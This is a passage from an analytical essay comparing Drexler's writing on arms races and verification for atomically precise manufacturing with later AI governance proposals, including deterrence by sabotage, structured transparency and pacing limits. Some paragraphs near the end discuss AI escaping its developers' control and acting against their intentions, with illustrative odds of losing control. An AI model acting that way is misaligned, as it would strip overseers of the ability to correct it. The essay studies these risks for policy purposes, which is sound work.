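The self-sufficiency that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) could bring might make war more likely. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes a world where many countries gain economic independence and enormous military power at the same time, and suggests that this could lead to "a terrible new arms race". A country that relies on foreign customers and suppliers loses trade if it attacks them. APM would reduce that loss, but it would also reduce the gains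 from conquest, and it's hard to say which effect would be larger.

Timing also weakens Drexler's argument, because the race would take place before the machines worked and produced abundance. Drexler and Pamlin answer that visible progress could calm fears of future scarcity early on. For this to work, governments would have to believe that APM was coming and that they would get a share of it.

### What openness would give away

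The comparison that makes arms control look difficult also makes openness look risky. If the critical resource is design information, an open database of results gives it to every participant and probably to many outsiders. A state could also join the common project, learn from it and run a secret one alongside. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a vast secret weapons programme. Other countries struggled to detect it because much of the work resembled ordinary biology.

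Secrecy also creates problems. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* describes another scenario, in which democracies ban the technology after researchers have published how to build a primitive version. Open research stops, but governments start secret programmes because they cannot trust each other to obey the ban, and small extremist groups continue their work too.

Drexler's plan would probably work best if states shared basic research and the early machines, which are not much use as weapons, but kept the designs for general-purpose nanofactories within a joint institution that every member could inspect. Drexler and Pamlin do not draw such a line between stages, and scientists would disagree about where to put it, since each machine is supposed to help make the next. It would still be easier to draw before anybody had a nanofactory.

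### Why a state might join

Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at −100, and sharing the technology at 50. It will prefer to race only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 75%. Drexler argues that abundance makes conquest less rewarding. If winning is therefore worth only 60, the threshold rises to about 94%. But if the government also expects its partners to cheat, so that sharing is worth nothing to it, the threshold falls to about 63%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that trust could matter more than the value of winning.

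They also suggest that states should make a deal early, when none of them can be confident of winning. But that is also when governments are least likely to believe in the technology. Drexler still wanted policy discussion to start relatively early, as he told Open Philanthropy, and he tries to start it in the book's last chapter.

Drexler also worried in 2015 that a discussion centred on arms control would frame APM in the wrong way. He wanted people who work on energy, climate, agriculture, clean water and medicine to take part from the beginning, because countries could gain together by solving problems in those fields. If governments thought about APM mainly in terms of conflicts it would make obsolete, he argued, they would adopt incoherent and needlessly risky policies. *Policy and Prospects* describes a ban that begins this way, with campaigners who portray the technology as almost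 purely military.

Drexler has a point about who should take part in the discussions, but the promise of clean water would not persuade a defence ministry to open its laboratories. The strongest reason for a leading state to accept that much intrusion is that it cannot otherwise know what its rivals are building. Drexler's proposal needs both the civilian and the military argument, and the military one will be hard to play down.

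### How Umbrello and Baum weigh the effects

Umbrello and Baum are less worried about an arms race. They note that only 10 of the world's roughly 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and that only two of those waged an open-ended race. They expect states to use APM mainly for precise, low-yield weapons, which militaries already prefer. If such weapons became cheap, Russia and the United States might feel able to give up their nuclear arsenals, and a failure of deterrence would no longer risk a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Umbrello and Baum think this benefit could be as large as that of solving climate change.

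They weigh this against the danger from terrorists and rogue states, which could build powerful arsenals small enough to hide. They think the two effects might cancel out, but tentatively expect a net benefit, because few groups want to cause global destruction and better surveillance could catch those that do.

The number of nuclear states is weak evidence about APM. Many countries stayed out of the nuclear race partly because bomb material is hard to make, and APM would have no such barrier. Umbrello and Baum also say little about Drexler's main fear, that a sudden lead would tempt one side to strike. They recommend treaties and suggest the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons as a model. Those talks began in 2014 and had not produced a ban by the end of 2025.

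They add up the value of APM for material wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, artificial intelligence and space travel, without putting numbers on any of them. They find benefits for wealth, the environment and space, and harm through AI. The effect of surveillance is unclear, because it could stop terrorists or keep a dictatorship in power permanently. They lean towards a positive total because the environmental benefit may be the largest item, but they stress that they cannot be sure.

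They acknowledge that a simple sum ignores connections between the items, and the connection between the military and surveillance items matters a great deal. The military result is positive partly because surveillance would restrain rogue groups. But surveillance dense enough to find a hidden arsenal the size of a suitcase could also find any dissident, so the sensors that improve the military item could make the surveillance item much worse.

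## The AI case: later proposals that reason the same way

Drexler later returned to the problem of finding hidden weapons without watching everyone, this time in his writing about AI. One reviewer noted that *Radical Abundance* leaves out advanced AI, though Drexler had warned about thinking machines in 1986 and had discussed AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference in London, Drexler said that people could once talk about nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that the reverse had since become true.

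### AI as a set of services

The talk previewed *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler's 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expects superintelligence to be a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, rather than the single agent with its own goals that people often imagine. One of his examples is a translation system that contains more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, yet only translates text. AI research consists of technical tasks that AI can take over one by one, so progress could accelerate without any system having the goal of improving itself.

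Drexler had made a similar change in nanotechnology when he replaced assemblers with factories. A nanofactory makes what its data file specifies, and an AI service does what somebody asks, so in both cases he worries mainly about what people will ask for. He told the audience that he was less concerned about whether organisations would make AI that follows their intentions than about "whether the organizations themselves are aligned with general goals".

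The comparison with factories is weaker for AI, because developers can build agents that pursue goals in the world and often have good commercial reasons to. Drexler accepts that many services, including self-driving cars, will be agents. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which sums up two years of his online essays, he argues that a drive to survive or gather resources comes from how people design a system, not from intelligence itself. He proposes that some AI systems suggest plans, others criticise them and people choose between them, so that safety never depends on trusting one component. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists when people might still want agents among the questions he leaves underexplored.

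### Why a bigger pie might favour a deal

In August 2024 Drexler published the essay "Paretotopian Goal Alignment". The name combines "utopia" with the economist's "Pareto improvement", a change that benefits some people and harms nobody. The argument comes from *Radical Abundance*, but AI now supplies the abundance. In *Framework*, Drexler imagines total resources growing a thousandfold and assumes that their value to a state rises with the logarithm of the amount, so each doubling is worth the same.

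Suppose a state holds half of everything. If the total grows a thousandfold and the state keeps its half, it gains ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units of value. If it wins a race and takes 90%, it gains about 7.5. It should therefore not race if racing carries more than an 8% chance of losing the whole gain, even if it is otherwise sure to win. If the total merely doubled, the two gains would be 0.69 and 1.28, and the state could accept a risk of up to 46%.

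Drexler specifies that the growth must come as one large step. If it came as ten separate doublings, a state might find the gamble attractive each time. The slow transition Hanson expects would soften the economic shock but also weaken this reason to cooperate.

Drexler now concedes that abundance "doesn't address security", which was the main weakness of the argument when he applied it to nanotechnology. He offers two new remedies: AI could help states deploy defensive systems so quickly and widely that attacking would be pointless, and negotiated inspections could confirm that the systems were only defensive.

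In 2013 Drexler and Pamlin feared that planners who misjudged new weapons would start wars. In the AI essays, Drexler instead treats uncertainty as a reason for restraint, arguing that no state should bet its existence on dominance when none can be confident of winning. Uncertainty could well have both effects, making one leader hesitate while a frightened rival assumes the worst.

### Inspecting without exposing everything

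In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) calls the proposed method of inspection structured transparency. Software would give inspectors answers to agreed questions and withhold the rest of the data. It could black out details, limit how many queries anyone makes, open records only for a set time, or require several parties to approve a search. A police force might learn that somebody had bought an unusual combination of laboratory supplies without seeing what everyone else bought. A state could show that its forces stayed within a treaty limit without revealing weapon designs.

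This suits a technology that is hard to contain better than the shared laboratories and open database that Drexler and Pamlin proposed for APM. But a government that can rewrite the list of permitted questions can use the same software to search for dissidents, and requiring several approvals protects nobody unless some approvers are free to refuse. The software also cannot search records that a secret laboratory never supplies. Drexler acknowledges that computing demands, reliability and trust are serious obstacles.

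### The economic shock

AI proposals by other writers share some of these premises. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that automation "may strike entire sectors at once", as Drexler did when he wrote of catastrophic success. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists economic disruption beside misuse and loss of control among his reasons for slowing down. The shock from AI could reach further than the one Drexler described. He expected "creative work" to remain the crucial labour once factories ran themselves, and AI can do much of that work too.

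Like Drexler's writing, the AI proposals contain few policies for displaced workers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on using AI to improve AI, and a slower pace across the industry. A slower pace would give workers longer to adjust, but none of the five provides for people who lose their jobs.

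The same is true of the "Manchester Compact", which Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four guardrails: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

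### Short leads

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, nominally the equivalent of a million researchers. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, they note, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A project that started six months before its rival would then have made five years of progress, at the earlier pace, by the time the rival began.

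The short leads Drexler described came mostly from producing proven weapons faster. AI could also speed up invention, which makes a sudden lead more plausible, although weapons would still need physical tests. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), likewise argued that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years and that people should prepare for the results beforehand.

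Amodei's fourth principle targets this acceleration. It would bar a company, for a set period after training, from using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days.

Under the formula from the military case, a six-month lead with one-month generations gives the leader a 64-fold advantage. Adding a 90-day wait to each generation would cut that to about 3-fold, while a 14-day wait would cut it only to about 17-fold. But a leader that waited 90 days while its rivals carried on would lose half of its six-month lead.

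In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

### Pre-emption

Drexler treats pre-emption as a disaster that openness might prevent, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of it to keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and then, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They suggest that states agree in advance how such a conflict would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

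The fear behind this has precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but argues that sabotage could escalate into war and would probably only delay AI. It adds that if companies made their systems very hard to hack, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would make any crisis far more dangerous.

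MAIM would suit AI better than APM, because satellites can find a giant data centre, whereas APM research could take place in ordinary laboratories. Its weakness is that a company can copy a trained model to other sites, so a rival has to act early, before it can be sure what the project will produce.

### Verification

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to fail because nobody could verify it, and each side would continue for fear that the other was working in secret. Drexler and Pamlin proposed addressing that problem by placing scientists in one another's laboratories. Amodei proposes something similar for companies. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that outside evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls.

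Amodei's evaluators, however, would protect the public from a careless company, while Drexler and Pamlin wanted to reassure rival governments. A Chinese general would have little reason to trust a report by American evaluators at an American company. The Manchester Compact comes closer to offering that reassurance, since it is meant to be international and Britain has offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute. The compact is still a proposal, and the institute has yet to publish the standards that governments would discuss.

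### Shared gains

Drexler and the later authors differ most on sharing. The closest match to cooperative development is an international consortium to build AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the idea and note that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project.

Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips, chip-making equipment and remote access to data centres. He rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Having more wealth to share does little to address that worry, which is about who will hold power.

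Abundance may even sharpen competition between companies. Drexler's logarithm is a reasonable assumption for a country, which gains less from each extra unit of wealth as it grows richer, but shareholders gain in proportion to revenue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Anthropic for boasting, ahead of its stock-market flotation, of a potential market worth $30 trillion a year. In a market of that size, raising a company's share from 50% to 90% would bring in another $12 trillion a year. Karpf blames the race on a handful of companies chasing market share and investors' money, and does not want the industry to regulate itself.

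Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, because "all it takes is the defection of one company". Yet his strategy of leading by example requires Anthropic to stay near the front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he considers inadequate.

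### Anticipation and influence

Drexler anticipated much of this reasoning, but he was not the first to apply it to AI. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which contains one of the earliest uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", considers AI and nanotechnology together. Gubrud argued that either molecular manufacturing or military production fully automated by AI would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable. Each side would feel pressure to begin a massive build-up first and, once the forces faced each other at close range, to strike first.

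Gubrud also expected wage labour and world trade to collapse. Countries would then lose a shared interest in peace just as new machines opened the oceans, Antarctica and space to rival claims. He disagreed with Drexler's later view of technological leads. He reasoned that building assemblers early would cost far more than building them a few years later, so followers could catch up cheaply and several countries would probably build them at about the same time. He proposed an integrated international security system, but warned that it could collapse if nations kept threatening one another with force.

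Gubrud cites Drexler's books of 1986 and 1992, so Drexler's influence on him is clear. The evidence that he influenced Amodei is much thinner. The two did have contact, since Open Philanthropy lists Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers, as a participant in its January 2015 interview with Drexler about ways to reduce the risks of APM. In *Part 2*, Amodei traces his own path through biology and the progress in AI he had seen by 2014.

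A shared source, nuclear history, explains most of the resemblance. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on it, from uranium controls to mutual assured destruction, and Drexler and Pamlin also used nuclear weapons as their main comparison. The idea that machines could quickly surpass their makers has a separate origin, in the work of Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. People who consider the same Cold War problems alongside a fast-moving technology will often reach the same worries independently.

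### How AI differs from APM

AI already exists, and private companies build it. Drexler struggled to interest governments in a machine that nobody had built, whereas Burnham could call the heads of the leading AI companies and ask what they were seeing. Legislators can also regulate a few identifiable firms. But states may be losing the chance to make an early deal, now that some companies and countries are visibly ahead.

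AI may also act against its makers' intentions, a danger with no counterpart in Drexler's account of APM. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. This is compatible with Drexler's proposal to build safe systems from parts that nobody fully trusts, but it means that much depends on every developer adopting such a design. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that one person could cause disaster by releasing one capable agent without safeguards.

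This danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate that APM did not. In the earlier illustration, a government preferred to race if its chance of winning was above 75%. If racing also carries a 20% chance that the AI escapes everyone's control, and that outcome is as bad as losing, the threshold rises to about 94%. If the chance of escape is 25%, racing is never better than sharing. These figures assume that a joint project would be safe and that the partners would not cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues think some governments would still accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

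Finally, unlike APM, AI depends on a scarce physical input. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, many of them made in Taiwan, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track these chips much as they track uranium. But a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can leak like an APM design file, and so can training methods. Rivals can also train their own models on a leading model's answers, which is known as distillation. Amodei therefore wants stronger security and action against distillation as well as chip controls.

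Someone who steals an AI model's weights still needs chips to run them, whereas a stolen nanofactory could be used to make more nanofactories. AI is therefore easier to control than APM for now, though harder than nuclear weapons. Chip controls might stop working once APM arrives, because Drexler told Open Philanthropy that nanofactories could make comparable chips from far fewer elements than today's industry uses. If AI invented nanofactories within a year or two, as Cotra expects, any country that obtained one could make its own chips, and tracking shipments from Taiwan would no longer reveal who could train an advanced model.
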